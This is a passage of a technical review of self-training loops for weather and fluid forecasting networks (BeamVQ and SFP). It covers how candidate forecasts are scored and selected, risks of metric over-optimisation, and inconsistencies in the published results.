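# Training forecasting models on their own highest-scoring predictions: feedback loops and reward over-optimisation

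## Forecasts, pseudo-labels and rewards

A forecasting model uses past observations to predict a future state or a sequence of future states. Models of weather and fluid flow usually learn from records of what happened next, but some researchers also train them on generated output. A learned generator produces several possible futures for the same starting point, a score ranks them, and the forecasting model trains on the highest-scoring ones. The clearest examples are *BeamVQ* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2024) and *Spatiotemporal Forecasting as Planning* (SFP; Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2025). Such a loop risks over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising while the quality it was meant to measure stops improving or falls.

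### Learning from observed futures

In *Beyond MSE*, for example, van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon (2026) trained a network to forecast rain in the Netherlands. The network receives 18 radar maps covering the past 90 minutes and outputs 12 more, one for every five minutes of the coming hour. Each map is a grid of 288 by 288 cells, each roughly a square kilometre, so a single forecast consists of almost a million rain amounts.

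The radar archive supplies the right answers, because for any past moment it also holds the maps of the following hour. The usual measure of the gap between forecast and observation is the mean squared error (MSE):

MSE = (1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is the observed rain in cell i, ŷᵢ is the forecast rain, and n is the number of cells. Gradient descent reduces this error. It calculates how a slight change in each parameter of the network would affect the error, then shifts all the parameters a small step in the direction that lowers it. Researchers call this supervised training and the observed future the label.

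Convection is chaotic, so the same 18 maps can precede quite different hours of weather. *ForeSay* (Ling, Luo and colleagues, 2026) separates two levels of uncertainty. The first is where a storm system moves and whether it grows or decays. The second is the exact place, shape and strength of its individual cells, which remain uncertain even when the first is known. The archive holds only one of the possible futures for each input.

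Suppose a storm will drop 10 mm of rain per hour on either town A or town B, with even odds, and the radar history can't be used to predict which. A forecast of 10 at A and 0 at B is exactly right half the time and off by 10 in both towns the other half, so its expected squared error is 50 per town. A forecast of 5 in both towns is always off by 5, so its squared error is 25 per town. Training on mean squared error therefore favours the second forecast, even though only one town will get rain.

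The average of the possible futures, weighted by their probabilities, has the lowest expected squared error, so networks trained to minimise that error produce blurred forecasts. *Physics-Guided Flow-Map Matching for Precipitation Nowcasting* (Nagashima et al., 2026) adds that the blur does most damage where there should be sharp storm cells. When trained on MSE, the Dutch network detected 84% of the grid cells with at least 0.5 mm/h of rain, but only 7% of those with 10 mm/h or more. This gap is due partly to blurring and partly to the rarity of heavy rain in the archive, which gives it little weight in an error averaged over all grid cells.

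A single best guess like this is a point forecast. An ensemble is a set of forecasts for the same period, each a possible future. In the example, a two-member ensemble would put the storm over A in one member and over B in the other. Physical weather models produce members by starting from slightly different initial conditions, and generative networks produce them by starting from different random noise. Eight independent members take eight times the computation of one, and someone must still decide how to use them. Averaging the two members in the example gives 5 mm/h in both towns again, which is the blur that Ling and colleagues describe in averaged ensembles. Picking one member keeps the storm sharp but requires a rule for choosing it.

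### Scores that count threshold crossings

Flood warnings depend on whether heavy rain arrives, so forecasters also use scores that count events. An event is rain in a cell at or above some threshold; *Skillful Precipitation Nowcasting using Deep Generative Models of Radar* (2021) gives 2, 5 and 10 mm/h as examples for low, medium and heavy rain. A hit is an event that was both forecast and observed, a miss is an observed event absent from the forecast, and a false alarm is the reverse. Three scores recur in the work on training loops:

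- The critical success index (CSI) is hits divided by the sum of hits, misses and false alarms.
- Frequency bias is the number of times an event is forecast divided by the number of times it occurs.
- Turbulent kinetic energy (TKE) error is the gap between the forecast and true energy in the fluctuations of a flow.

If 100 cells had heavy rain and the forecast showed it in 80, with 50 cells in both groups, there are 50 hits, 50 misses and 30 false alarms. CSI is then 50/130, or 0.38, and frequency bias is 80/100, or 0.8, which means the forecast showed heavy rain in too few cells. For the TKE error, Wu and colleagues, in the 2024 BeamVQ paper, calculate the energy from two components of the fluid's velocity. They take the mean squared departure of each component from its average over time and halve the sum.

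CSI is easy to compute but hard to train on, because its slope is zero almost everywhere and so gives gradient descent no direction to move in. Suppose 12 mm/h of rain fell in a cell, the forecast was 9.0 mm/h and the threshold is 10. Raising the forecast to 9.1 improves it slightly, but the cell still counts as a miss and CSI does not change. At 10 the miss becomes a hit and CSI jumps. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Advanced Torrential Loss Function for Precipitation Forecasting*, conclude that gradient descent cannot optimise CSI directly. The *CIRA Guide to Custom Loss Functions for Neural Networks in Environmental Sciences* (2021) likewise allows the hard-threshold version only as a metric for evaluating a network, not as a training loss.

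This argument from thresholds is the main one for the loop, but it applies only to CSI and similar metrics. In the SFP paper, Wu and colleagues also list turbulent kinetic energy among the measures that are "often non-differentiable", but its formula consists of averages and squares, which are differentiable.

There are other ways around this problem, even for CSI. Choi and colleagues replaced the hard step with a steep but smooth curve, though they did this for a count of wrongly classified cells, which is simpler than CSI. A standard network trained this way reached a CSI of 0.417 for forecasts one hour ahead, compared with 0.351 when trained on MSE. In *AlignPre*, Yu, Lin and Li (2026) fine-tuned a generative rain model using a similarly smoothed threshold. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn a higher numerical reward, needs only a score's value, not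 its slope. *Skillful and realistic precipitation forecasting with reinforced diffusion* (2026) applies it to rain, with a reward that combines frequency bias and a measure of spatial skill. Van Nieuwkoop and Mehrkanoon raised CSI at 10 mm/h from 0.059 to 0.174 by training the Dutch network to estimate the amount that actual rainfall should exceed only one time in ten, though that output also had a somewhat larger share of false alarms.

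The loop's advantage over these methods is that it works with any score a computer can evaluate, because the score only has to rank finished forecasts. The training step uses ordinary squared error, with the highest-scoring forecast as a target.

### Confident labels and high-scoring labels

Self-training means training a model on labels that it, or a system built around it, has produced. The idea dates from the 1960s and comes from classification, the task of sorting inputs into fixed categories, where unlabelled inputs are often plentiful and labels expensive. *Self-Training* (Amini, Feofanov and colleagues, 2022) describes the standard procedure. A classifier first learns from the labelled examples. It then predicts categories for the unlabelled ones, keeps the predictions whose confidence exceeds a threshold, and retrains on the enlarged set. The cycle repeats until no unlabelled examples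 remain or none passes the threshold.

The generated labels are pseudo-labels, which are outputs used as training targets in place of observations. The name comes from *Pseudo-Label* (Lee, 2013), which *A Review of Pseudo-Labeling for Computer Vision* (Kage, Rothenberger and colleagues, 2024) describes as the first application of the method to deep learning for images. Lee treated the category with the highest predicted probability as the true label. The pseudo-labels had no weight at the start of training and gained weight gradually, because too much weight disturbs learning from the real labels. With 600 labelled images of handwritten digits and many more unlabelled ones, the method reduced the error rate from 8.57% to 5.03%.

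Filtering pseudo-labels by confidence is sensible if a classifier makes most of its mistakes on borderline cases. This is the usual assumption, but it can fail. Amini and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on few examples may have biased confidence estimates, and they cite earlier work on a snowball effect in which wrong pseudo-labels lead to more wrong ones.

The two ingredients, unlabelled inputs and confidence, do not carry over neatly to rain. Unlabelled inputs are scarce because the radar keeps running and records what followed nearly every past input within the hour. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in a second *BeamVQ* paper, say that they have no extra unlabelled data and that existing self-training strategies therefore do not suit their problem. They instead use pseudo-labels for inputs whose true outcome is already in the archive, because the archive shows only one future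 per input and few extreme events, and generated futures might fill some of the gaps. Confidence is also missing, because a point forecast is a map of rain amounts with no probability attached.

BeamVQ and SFP put a reward in its place. The reward is the number by which the candidates are ranked, a candidate being one of the several futures generated for the same input. In symbols, with x for the input, the two selection rules are:

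- Confidence: take the category y with the largest p(y | x), and keep it if p(y | x) is above a threshold.
- Reward: generate candidates ỹ₁, …, ỹ_K, and take the one with the largest score S(ỹₖ).

(Pseudo-labels in forecasting do not have to involve a reward. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Data are Good Labels*, take theirs from the intermediate results of a network that reconstructs the data, and use them to replace parts of a time series.)

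A confidence-selected label repeats what the model already favoured. Lee showed that training on such labels amounts to pushing the predicted probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the model becomes more confident in its existing predictions. A reward-selected label can instead be a future to which the model gave a low probability, or one that its averaged forecast had smoothed away. This is attractive because a sharp storm over town A can become a training target, but it is also risky because the only reason to prefer that storm is its score.

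Wu and colleagues make this contrast in the SFP paper and regard external evaluation as a more targeted and powerful signal than confidence. How much external evaluation adds depends on what goes into the score. An observation-based score compares a candidate with what happened. If the storm hit A, CSI will be higher for the candidate with the storm over A, so the label carries information about the outcome. An observation-free score uses the candidate alone, for instance by checking whether it obeys a conservation law. The candidates with the storm over A and over B may both obey the law, and if one then scores slightly higher, the difference has nothing to do with where the rain fell.

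### Looking several steps ahead

The simulator is the learned model that generates the candidates. The papers also call it a world model, a term from reinforcement learning. It is a neural network fitted to data, and the futures it generates are not guaranteed to be physically possible.

A rollout is a multi-step forecast in which the model feeds each output back in as input for the next step. The Dutch network forecasts one hour, but a rollout could in principle extend this to three. For the second hour, its 18 input maps would be the last 6 observed maps and the 12 it had just produced. For the third hour, all 18 would be its own output, and any error in them would carry into all later output.

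Five candidates per step over 12 steps make 5¹², or about 244 million, different sequences. Beam search avoids scoring them all by extending several partial sequences step by step and keeping only the highest-scoring ones. If it keeps five, it generates five candidates at the first step and 25 at each of the other 11, which is 280 in total. It ranks sequences by their return, the sum of the rewards over the steps generated so far (Wang and colleagues also describe a version that gives recent steps more weight). As a result, it can drop a sequence that starts badly but would have ended well.

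### Two sources of error

Goodhart's law is the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. CSI summarises forecast quality reasonably well when no model has been trained on it, but a model trained on the forecasts with the highest CSI may learn to raise its score without making its forecasts more useful. For example, Yu and colleagues warn that rewards of this kind can encourage forecasts with too much rain.

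Errors can enter such a loop through the score, which may rank a worse future above a better one, and through the simulator, which may generate futures that could not happen. A good score only partly protects against a bad simulator, because if all ten candidates are physically impossible, the model will train on an impossible one even when the score picks the best.

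## How the training loop works, step by step

The training loops in the 2024 BeamVQ, 2025 BeamVQ and SFP papers differ mainly in how they use the selected candidates and how much the observed outcome still influences training.

As a running example, suppose the storm dropped 10 mm/h of rain on town A and none on town B, written (10, 0). The forecasting model outputs the blurred forecast (5, 5), and the candidates are (9, 2), (6, 5) and (1, 9).

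### Turning one forecast into several

An ordinary forecasting network always gives the same output for the same input, so there are no alternative predictions to score and choose between. All three versions solve this with vector quantisation, which replaces a vector with the closest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook or code bank. The technique comes from the VQ-VAE (vector-quantised variational autoencoder). Its encoder compresses an image into vectors and replaces each one with its closest codebook entry, and its decoder reconstructs the image from those entries.

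A standard VQ-VAE uses only the closest entry, whereas BeamVQ uses the K closest. If z is the encoder's vector and e₁, …, e_N are the codebook entries, BeamVQ picks the K entries with the smallest values of

‖z − eⱼ‖²

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared differences. Decoding each of these entries gives K outputs instead of one. The codebook in the experiments had 1,024 entries of 64 numbers each, and K was 5 or 10.

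In the 2024 version, Wu, Shi and colleagues put the codebook between the forecasting model's encoder and decoder, so the method works with any model that has both parts. They call the result a probabilistic model, but it picks the K nearest entries deterministically, and no term in the training loss makes nearer entries correspond to more probable weather. Ten candidates therefore come from the ten nearest codebook entries and are not random draws from the weather that could follow.

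Training the codebook takes some extra work, because the lookup is a hard step like the threshold in CSI. A small change in z usually leaves the same entry closest, so the decoder's output stays the same and the slope is zero. The 2024 loss therefore adds two terms to the squared error:

L = λ · MSE + β‖z − sg(e)‖² + γ‖sg(z) − e‖²

Here e is the chosen entry, and sg ("stop gradient") means that gradient descent treats the bracketed expression as a constant. The β term moves the encoder's vector towards the entry, and the γ term moves the entry towards the vector. The weights λ, β and γ set the balance between the three terms.

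### Adding the winners to the training set

The 2024 version leaves the loss alone after that and changes the data. It starts with a dataset D of inputs and observed futures and builds up a second dataset, D_high, of inputs and pseudo-labels:

1. For the first 100 epochs (passes through the training data), the model trains on D only.
2. Beam search then runs on every training input. At each step it extends each of K partial sequences in K ways, decodes all K² results, scores them with a physics score F and keeps the best K.
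3. The sequence with the highest final score, y*, goes into D_high, as does every other final sequence whose score reaches a threshold.
4. The model trains on the enlarged dataset, D_next = D ∪ D_high, with the same loss as before.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat every 50 epochs until epoch 200, then every 10 epochs until epoch 500.

In symbols, step 3 is

D_high ← D_high ∪ {(x, yⁱ) : yⁱ = y* or F(yⁱ) ≥ threshold}

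The union keeps every pseudo-label in the training set. A label the model generated at epoch 100 is still a training target at epoch 490, even if the model could by then produce a better one.

The search takes a lot of computation. In an example from Wu, Shi and colleagues, forecasting 100 frames with K = 5 requires decoding 100 × 5² = 2,500 states. They reduce this to 250 by predicting ten frames at a time, but the search can then use the score only once every ten frames.

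The paper contains two versions of the selection rule. Under the formula above, the winner always enters D_high and other candidates can join it. In the pseudocode, only the winner can enter, and only if its score reaches the threshold. Wu, Shi and colleagues set the threshold at "the first quartile of all candidate's scores". The first quartile usually means the value that a quarter of the scores fall below, so about three quarters of the candidates would pass.

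The formula and the pseudocode would produce very different training data. A full run of 500 epochs has 32 rounds of self-training, two before epoch 200 and 30 from then on. With five final candidates per input, the formula would add almost four pseudo-labels per input per round, or about 120 for each observed future by the end. With one search per input per round, the pseudocode would add at most 32. The two rules also differ on difficult inputs. If all the candidates for a violent flow score badly compared with those for calmer flows, the formula still adds the best of them, while the pseudocode adds nothing and the model trains on the observation alone.

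Suppose F rewards candidates whose total rainfall matches the 10 mm/h that the storm is known to carry. The three candidates total 11, 11 and 10, so (1, 9) scores highest, although it puts the storm over the wrong town. The union now holds two targets for the same input, (10, 0) from the radar and (1, 9) from the model. Squared error over the two is lowest at their average, (5.5, 4.5). The observation still moves the forecast towards A, but each further pseudo-label reduces the observation's influence.

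### Keeping the observation in the loss

Wang and colleagues rearranged the parts in 2025. They first train a forecasting model f on observed data to predict one step ahead, so that it turns an input x into a forecast ŷ = f(x). They then train a separate VQ-VAE, which finds the K codebook entries closest to the compressed form of ŷ and decodes them into K variants, ỹ₁ to ỹ_K. After that, they freeze the VQ-VAE's parameters and continue training only the forecasting model.

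The VQ-VAE's loss compares only ỹ₁, the variant from the closest entry, with the observed future. The other variants have no target and come from entries that the network learned to use when decoding other forecasts. Whether they make sense as alternatives to this forecast depends on how well the codebook is organised.

In the main loop, a metric M such as CSI compares each variant with the observation y:

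s_k = M(ỹ_k, y)

The variant with the highest s_k is ỹ*, and the average of the K′ highest-scoring variants is ȳ. The forecasting model then takes a gradient step to reduce

L = ‖ỹ* − y‖² + λ‖ŷ − ȳ‖²

The storm example can be scored by CSI with a threshold of 5 mm/h, which the observed rain reached only at A. The variant (9, 2) has one hit and no errors, so its CSI is 1. The variant (6, 5) has a hit at A and a false alarm at B, so its CSI is 0.5. The variant (1, 9) has a miss and a false alarm, so its CSI is 0. The best variant, (9, 2), is at a squared distance of 1 + 4 = 5 from the observation. With K′ = 2, the average of the two highest-scoring variants is (7.5, 3.5), and the forecast (5, 5) is at a squared distance of 6.25 + 2.25 = 8.5 from that average. The loss is therefore 5 + 8.5λ.

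Both terms favour a storm over A. The pull towards the average uses a pseudo-label, but M selected the members of that average using the observed rainfall. Averaging brings back some of the blur, since (7.5, 3.5) is less sharp than (9, 2).

However, the first term may not train the forecasting model, which affects ỹ* only through the codebook lookup. If the model's forecast moves from (5, 5) to (5.1, 4.9), the lookup will probably return the same entries, so the frozen decoder will produce the same variants and the term will stay at 5. The term's slope is then zero, so it provides no training signal. Networks of this kind usually avoid the problem by copying the gradient across the lookup as though the lookup were not there. Wang and colleagues may well do this too, but their equations don't include it. Without it, only the pull towards the pseudo-label would move the forecasting model.

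Wang and colleagues describe the averages as extra samples that "iteratively augment" the dataset, as in 2024, but in their equations the loop recalculates ȳ at every update without storing it. The settings still include a first-quartile threshold, which the 2025 equations don't use. As written, only the forecasting model's parameters carry over from one round to the next, so a bad pseudo-label can do lasting damage only through its effect on them.

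The paper also offers a theorem on how to choose K, but K doesn't appear in the problem it solves. That problem is to find a sampling probability πᵢ for each candidate i, favouring candidates unlike one another while keeping Σ πᵢTᵢ below a set limit. Tᵢ is the estimated chance that candidate i fails the selection criterion, so the limit caps the expected share of bad candidates. This is a reasonable way to trade variety against quality, but the proof assumes that the candidates are independent, which variants of a single forecast are not. The training algorithm never uses πᵢ, and K stays at 5 or 10.

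### Training on the winner alone

SFP uses the vocabulary of reinforcement learning. The forecasting model is the agent, its rule for responding to an input is the policy π, and its output is an action. The action is a latent vector, a compressed code that the simulator decodes into a map of rain or velocity.

Wu, Gao and colleagues train the simulator first. Its encoder compresses the true next state y into a grid of vectors, and the simulator replaces each vector with its closest codebook entry. The decoder receives these entries and a summary of the current state, and the simulator learns by trying to reproduce y. At this stage its task is closer to copying than to forecasting, because it receives y as input and only has to reconstruct it after compression. Wu, Gao and colleagues then freeze the simulator.

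During the main loop there is no true future for the simulator to encode, so the agent's action takes its place. Each round has four steps:

1. The agent turns the current state s into an action, a = π(s).
2. The simulator generates candidates from the action, and beam search keeps ten of them.
3. A score S ranks the ten, and the highest-scoring candidate becomes the label: ŷ* = argmax S(ŷ_b), for b from 1 to 10.
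4. The agent takes a gradient step to reduce the policy loss, L = ‖P(π(s)) − ŷ*‖².

P is a small network that converts the action into a map that the loss can compare with the label. This formula does not include the observed future y, which appears in the 2025 BeamVQ loss and in the 2024 training set.

With the total-rainfall score, the label in the storm example is (1, 9). The loss for the forecast (5, 5) is 16 + 16 = 32. It falls only as the forecast moves the storm towards B, and no other term pulls the storm back towards A. If S were CSI, calculated against the observation, the label would be (9, 2) and the forecast would move in the right direction. Training would still push it towards (9, 2) instead of (10, 0), because the loss reaches zero at the best candidate. Observations can therefore influence the agent in SFP only indirectly, through the simulator's training and perhaps through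 the score.

The agent could also start out as a model already trained on observations, since Wu, Gao and colleagues describe SFP as an addition to existing forecasting models. None of their equations describes this earlier training, and if it happened, the policy loss does nothing to preserve what the model learned from it.

The loop also differs from the objective that Wu, Gao and colleagues set out to optimise, which defines an action's reward as the average score of the futures the simulator generates from it. Step 3 uses the maximum score instead. If three candidates score 1, 0.5 and 0, their average is 0.5, but the agent trains on the candidate that scored 1. An action that leads to one excellent future and nine poor ones can therefore supply as good a label as one that leads to ten excellent futures.

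It is also unclear what sequence the beam search builds, because the label in the formulas is a single state, one step ahead. The search might run over several time steps and keep only the first state, or it might build one state piece by piece. A candidate's score could depend on what happens later only if the search runs over several time steps.

### The three versions compared

The table follows the equations where these conflict with the surrounding text.

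| | BeamVQ, 2024 | BeamVQ, 2025 | SFP, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What generates the candidates | The forecasting model, with a codebook between its encoder and decoder | A separate VQ-VAE applied to the model's forecast | A separate simulator, steered by the model's latent output |
| What is frozen in the loop | Nothing | The VQ-VAE | The simulator |
| Does the training score use the observation? | Unclear: F takes only the candidate | Yes: M takes the candidate and the observation | Unclear: S takes only the candidate |
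| Label | The winner and all candidates above a threshold | The observation, plus the average of the top K′ variants | The winner |
| Are observations in the loss? | Yes, alongside a growing number of pseudo-labels | Yes, in every update | No |
| What persists between rounds | Model parameters and all earlier pseudo-labels | Model parameters | Model parameters |

In 2024, the part of the model that generates the candidates also trains on them, so a mistake can feed directly into the next round's candidates. In 2025, the networks that generate candidates are frozen, which prevents this drift but also keeps them from correcting their mistakes. The forecasting model can still change what they produce by sending them different inputs.

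### What the score compares

The two "unclear" entries come from a gap in the notation. Wu, Gao and colleagues write the SFP score as S(ŷ), a function of the candidate alone. They then name CSI, turbulent kinetic energy and structural similarity (SSIM) as the reward signals. CSI counts hits and misses, which don't exist without an observation. SSIM measures how alike two images are in brightness, contrast and structure, and their own formula for it has two arguments:

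SSIM(x, y) = (2μₓμ_y + C₁)(2σₓ_y + C₂) / ((μₓ² + μ_y² + C₁)(σₓ² + σ_y² + C₂))

The μ terms are the means of the two images, σₓ² and σ_y² are their variances, σₓ_y is their covariance, and C₁ and C₂ are constants. The mean and variance of a candidate can be computed from the candidate alone, but the covariance requires a second image.

The 2024 paper has the same problem in a milder form. One of its three physics scores is the divergence of the velocity field, which measures how much fluid appears or disappears at each point:

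Divergence = (1/M) Σ |∇ · wⱼ|

Here wⱼ is the velocity at point j and M is the number of points. An incompressible fluid should have zero divergence, so any candidate can be checked against this rule without knowing what happened. The score has to be the negative of the divergence because the search keeps the highest values. The other two scores are turbulent kinetic energy and the energy spectrum, which describes how that energy divides between large and small eddies. Both can be calculated from a candidate, but using them to judge whether one candidate is better than another requires a true value for comparison.

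All three of these scores also require velocities, but SEVIR, one of the five datasets in the 2024 experiments, contains satellite and radar images of storms and has no velocity field. Wu, Shi and colleagues report results on SEVIR but don't name a score that could have ranked the candidates there. In a separate test on turbulence, they replaced the physics scores with mean squared error, which requires the observation, so F must have had access to the observation in at least that case.

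In training, S(ŷ) may be shorthand for S(ŷ, y), since the archive contains the observed future for each input. The 2025 BeamVQ paper includes the observation explicitly, writing M(ỹ, y). *RLVR World* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to models that predict video, and its reward also compares predicted frames with the real ones.

That explanation doesn't hold after training, because all three versions also use beam search to make forecasts. In the 2024 version, the highest-scoring sequence becomes the forecast. Forecasts with SFP took seven to nine times as long as forecasts from the same models without it, which Wu, Gao and colleagues attribute to the beam search. No program can calculate CSI while making a real forecast, because y is still in the future. Wang and colleagues accordingly write the score as M(ỹ, y) in training and S(ỹ) in the forecasting algorithm, but they never define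 S.

The paper also gives two conflicting ways to add up S over the steps of a rollout. Both discount some steps using a number α between 0 and 1, and they agree only if α is 1. In the formula, a step's weight is α raised to the number of steps after it, so later steps count most. In the pseudocode, the first step has full weight and each later step's weight is α raised to its number in the sequence, so later steps count least. With α = 0.9 and a forecast of ten steps, the formula gives the first step a weight of 0.39 and the tenth a weight of 1, while the pseudocode gives them weights of 1 and 0.35.

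S could be one of several things:

- **A physical check on the candidate.** Divergence would work for fluid flow, but it can't rank storm images from SEVIR, and a check of total rainfall would pick the wrong town in the example.
- **A prediction of the score.** A further network could estimate the CSI that a candidate is likely to achieve. None of the three papers describes one.
- **The real metric, calculated against the test data.** This is possible in an experiment, because the outcomes of past storms are on file. The search would then choose among the candidates with the help of the answer, and the test results would overstate how well the method could forecast tomorrow's weather.

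The papers don't show which of these the experiments used, and the difference matters. In the 2024 turbulence test, most of the reduction in error remained when Wu, Shi and colleagues left out self-training and kept the beam search. Both 2025 papers name a public code repository, where the arguments passed to the scoring function during testing would show which option the experiments used.

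## What the published experiments show

In the 2024 BeamVQ paper, Wu, Shi and colleagues tested ten forecasting models with and without the loop on five datasets. The 2025 BeamVQ paper and the SFP paper use the same ten models. The models include ConvLSTM, which reads images one at a time and keeps a memory of earlier ones; SimVP-v2, which comes from video prediction; and the Fourier neural operator (FNO), which learns the solutions of physical equations.

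Of the five datasets, only SEVIR, a set of storm images, consists of real observations. The other four are computer simulations of turbulence, combustion, shallow water and convection, so the "true" future in these is the output of a physics solver. In 2025, Wang and colleagues added a test on marine heatwaves with three models.

### Gains and costs

The loop improved almost every combination of model and dataset, but by very different amounts. These rows show the range:

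| Dataset | Model | Measure | Without the loop | With the loop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Turbulence | ConvLSTM | Squared error | 0.4094 | 0.1277 |
| Turbulence | ConvLSTM | TKE error | 0.55 | 0.18 |
| Storms | SimVP-v2 | Squared error | 0.0063 | 0.0032 |
| Storms | SimVP-v2 | CSI | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Storms | CNO (a convolutional neural operator) | Squared error | 0.0056 | 0.0053 |
| Combustion | Earthfarseer | Squared error | 0.1176 | 0.1092 |
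| Marine heatwaves | SimVP | Squared error | 0.0924 | 0.0653 |

SFP also reduced error in long rollouts. When the models predicted 50 frames of shallow-water flow from five, the relative error in water height fell from 0.1987 to 0.0965 for CNO, but only from 0.0981 to 0.0911 for FNO. Wu, Gao and colleagues also trained SFP on 10% to 100% of the data and found the largest advantage at 10%.

To check that the gains weren't luck, the researchers trained three of the models five times each on turbulence and storms. The improvement is clear in five of the six comparisons. In the sixth, CNO on storms, the error fell from 0.0057 ± 0.0005 to 0.0053 ± 0.0006. That drop is smaller than the variation between runs, although both 2025 papers call the method's advantage statistically significant throughout.

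Squared error and CSI improved together on storms, with SimVP-v2's squared error falling by half. This is surprising because the baseline networks were trained to minimise squared error, which favours blurred forecasts, so making storms sharper should tend to raise it.

One explanation is that the baselines were far from the lowest possible squared error, which left room to improve on both measures. This was clearly true of some models. Earthformer's squared error on turbulence was 1.8720 without the loop, more than four times that of the next-worst model, and 0.1202 with it. The other explanation is that the beam search had access to the true outcome during testing, which the papers' notation does not rule out. The simulated flows are weaker evidence of this than the storms, because their future follows from their starting state, so a better network could greatly reduce the error without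 that access.

SFP slows forecasting more than training. On storms, it raised ConvLSTM's training time from 8.5 to 12 hours and the time needed for a forecast from 210 to 1,650 milliseconds. The number of parameters rose from 25.8 to 42.1 million. Even the slowest case, 9.2 seconds for Earthformer on combustion, would be fast enough for forecasting rain an hour ahead. But a fair test would give the baseline the same resources, for example as a larger network or an ensemble of eight, and none of the papers includes such a test.

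### What each part contributed

An ablation removes or replaces one part of a method at a time to see how much it matters. Wu, Shi and colleagues did this for FNO on turbulence:

| Variant | Squared error | TKE error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FNO alone | 0.2237 | 0.3964 |
| FNO with a codebook only | 0.1872 | 0.3652 |
| BeamVQ, selecting by squared error | 0.1654 | 0.2847 |
| FNO with the physical equations in its loss | 0.1249 | 0.2342 |
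| BeamVQ without beam search | 0.1207 | 0.2003 |
| BeamVQ without self-training | 0.1118 | 0.1872 |
| Full BeamVQ | 0.1005 | 0.1572 |

The full method reduced squared error by 0.1232. Without self-training, it still reduced the error by 0.1119, or 91% as much, so retraining on the selected forecasts added only a modest part of the gain once beam search was in place. For TKE error, the method without self-training achieved 87% of the full reduction.

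Self-training looks more important in the variant without beam search, which kept 84% of the reduction in squared error. Self-training and beam search seem largely to substitute for each other. However, beam search both selects the pseudo-labels and makes the final forecast, and the paper doesn't specify whether the variant removed it from one or both of these steps.

A separate test of codebook sizes also suggests that much of the gain comes before self-training. FNO with BeamVQ reached a squared error of 0.1271 after 100 epochs. In the 2024 schedule, self-training begins after the first 100 epochs, so if this test followed that schedule, the model had not trained on any pseudo-labels.

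The physics-informed neural operator (PINO) adds a penalty to the training loss for predictions that violate the equations of the flow. It achieved 80% of BeamVQ's reduction in squared error without the loop's candidates, search or pseudo-labels. PINO can be used only where researchers know the equations and can write them into the loss, so it would not help with a score like CSI.

The strangest result is that the BeamVQ variant that selects candidates by squared error had a squared error of 0.1654, compared with 0.1005 for the variant that selects by physics scores. Selecting by squared error should help on that measure, yet this variant also did worse than the one with no beam search. The result is hard to explain if the search picked the candidates closest to the true outcome during testing, and without access to that outcome it could not have calculated their squared error. Perhaps selecting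 by squared error favoured blurred pseudo-labels during training, but neither BeamVQ paper explains the result.

Wu, Gao and colleagues ran a similar ablation for SFP and found that replacing the TKE reward with squared error raised TKE error more than any other change they tested. They conclude that optimising the relevant metric directly is the key to the method. This is reasonable for TKE error, but it doesn't explain why squared error also got worse in the BeamVQ test.

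### Errors and repeated figures in the tables

In the 2024 results, ResNet's squared error on convection rose from 0.1599 to 0.2561 with BeamVQ, although the text says that all models had significantly lower errors. The 2025 paper replaces 0.2561 with 0.1283, a reduction in error, but still gives the average improvement on convection as 18.97%. That average fits the old figure, because the individual rows average about 18.8% with the old figure and 26.8% with the new one. Wang and colleagues don't explain the change, which could be a corrected typing error or the result of a new run.

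The other 49 squared errors for BeamVQ are identical to four decimal places in the two papers, even though the algorithm changed and the batch size (the number of examples per training step) fell from 100 to 10. A new algorithm would normally produce at least slightly different errors.

The SFP paper also repeats the BeamVQ squared errors for all ten models on storms, turbulence and combustion. Its table of five repeated runs matches the one in the 2025 BeamVQ paper, including the standard deviations. The three papers therefore provide essentially one set of squared errors, and it is unclear which version of the loop produced it.

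The SFP paper's summary figures have problems of their own:

- It gives the average reduction in squared error on turbulence as 56.2%, but the rows average about 35.7%.
- It lists ConvLSTM's gain in CSI on storms as 42.8% in the table of costs. The main results show a rise from 0.28 to 0.42, which is 50%.
- It gives FNO's TKE errors on turbulence as 0.41 and 0.17, whereas the BeamVQ ablation has 0.3964 and 0.1572 for the same model with the same squared errors.

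None of this shows that the loop fails, and the gains in most rows are much larger than the discrepancies. But the individual rows are a better guide than the averages, and the papers can't be treated as confirming one another.

### Comparison with direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is another way to train on a score that has no useful gradient. It uses pairs of outputs for the same input, one preferred and one rejected. Training makes the preferred output more probable and the rejected one less probable, relative to a frozen copy of the original model.

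Wu, Gao and colleagues report that DPO frequently collapsed during training on several models, while SFP remained stable. They attribute this to SFP's separately trained, frozen simulator, but did not test that explanation, for example by training the simulator alongside the agent. The 2024 BeamVQ loop did train its generator on the forecasts it had selected, and Wu, Shi and colleagues report no collapse, so freezing the simulator may not be what kept SFP stable.

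The difference could also come from the loss functions. SFP's squared error is lowest when the forecast equals the label, whereas DPO's loss can keep falling as the model moves further from the rejected forecast. Only the settings that limit DPO training stop the model from moving too far. Wu, Gao and colleagues don't give those settings or explain how they calculated the probabilities that DPO needs, which a point forecast doesn't supply.

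*SynCast* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2025) improved forecasts on three radar datasets by applying DPO to a diffusion model, which generates rain maps by gradually removing random noise. For each input, they generated several forecasts and added the average of those forecasts as another candidate. They then compared each frame with the radar observations and paired the best and worst frames for each lead time. The method also worked with other diffusion models. Using DPO in forecasting therefore does not always lead to the collapse seen in the SFP experiments.

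Xu and colleagues also checked how choosing pairs by CSI alone affected the false alarm ratio (the share of forecast events that did not happen), a check missing from the SFP experiments. CSI kept improving, but the false alarm ratio got worse. They had to train against false alarms first, then raise CSI under a constraint that preserved the earlier progress.

### What the papers did not measure

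The BeamVQ and SFP papers don't show whether something similar happened in their loops. Very different forecasts can have a CSI of 0.65. If 100 events occurred, a model could reach that score with 65 hits and no false alarms (a frequency bias of 0.65) or with 100 hits and 54 false alarms (a frequency bias of 1.54). The fall in squared error on storms is some evidence against severe over-forecasting, but it can't replace a direct count of forecast events.

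Several results that would help to detect over-optimisation are missing:

- **Results by round.** The full 2024 schedule has 32 rounds of self-training, but the tables contain only final results. Training could also stop early, and the papers give neither the rule for stopping nor the epoch at which it happened. All of the benefit might have come from the first few rounds.
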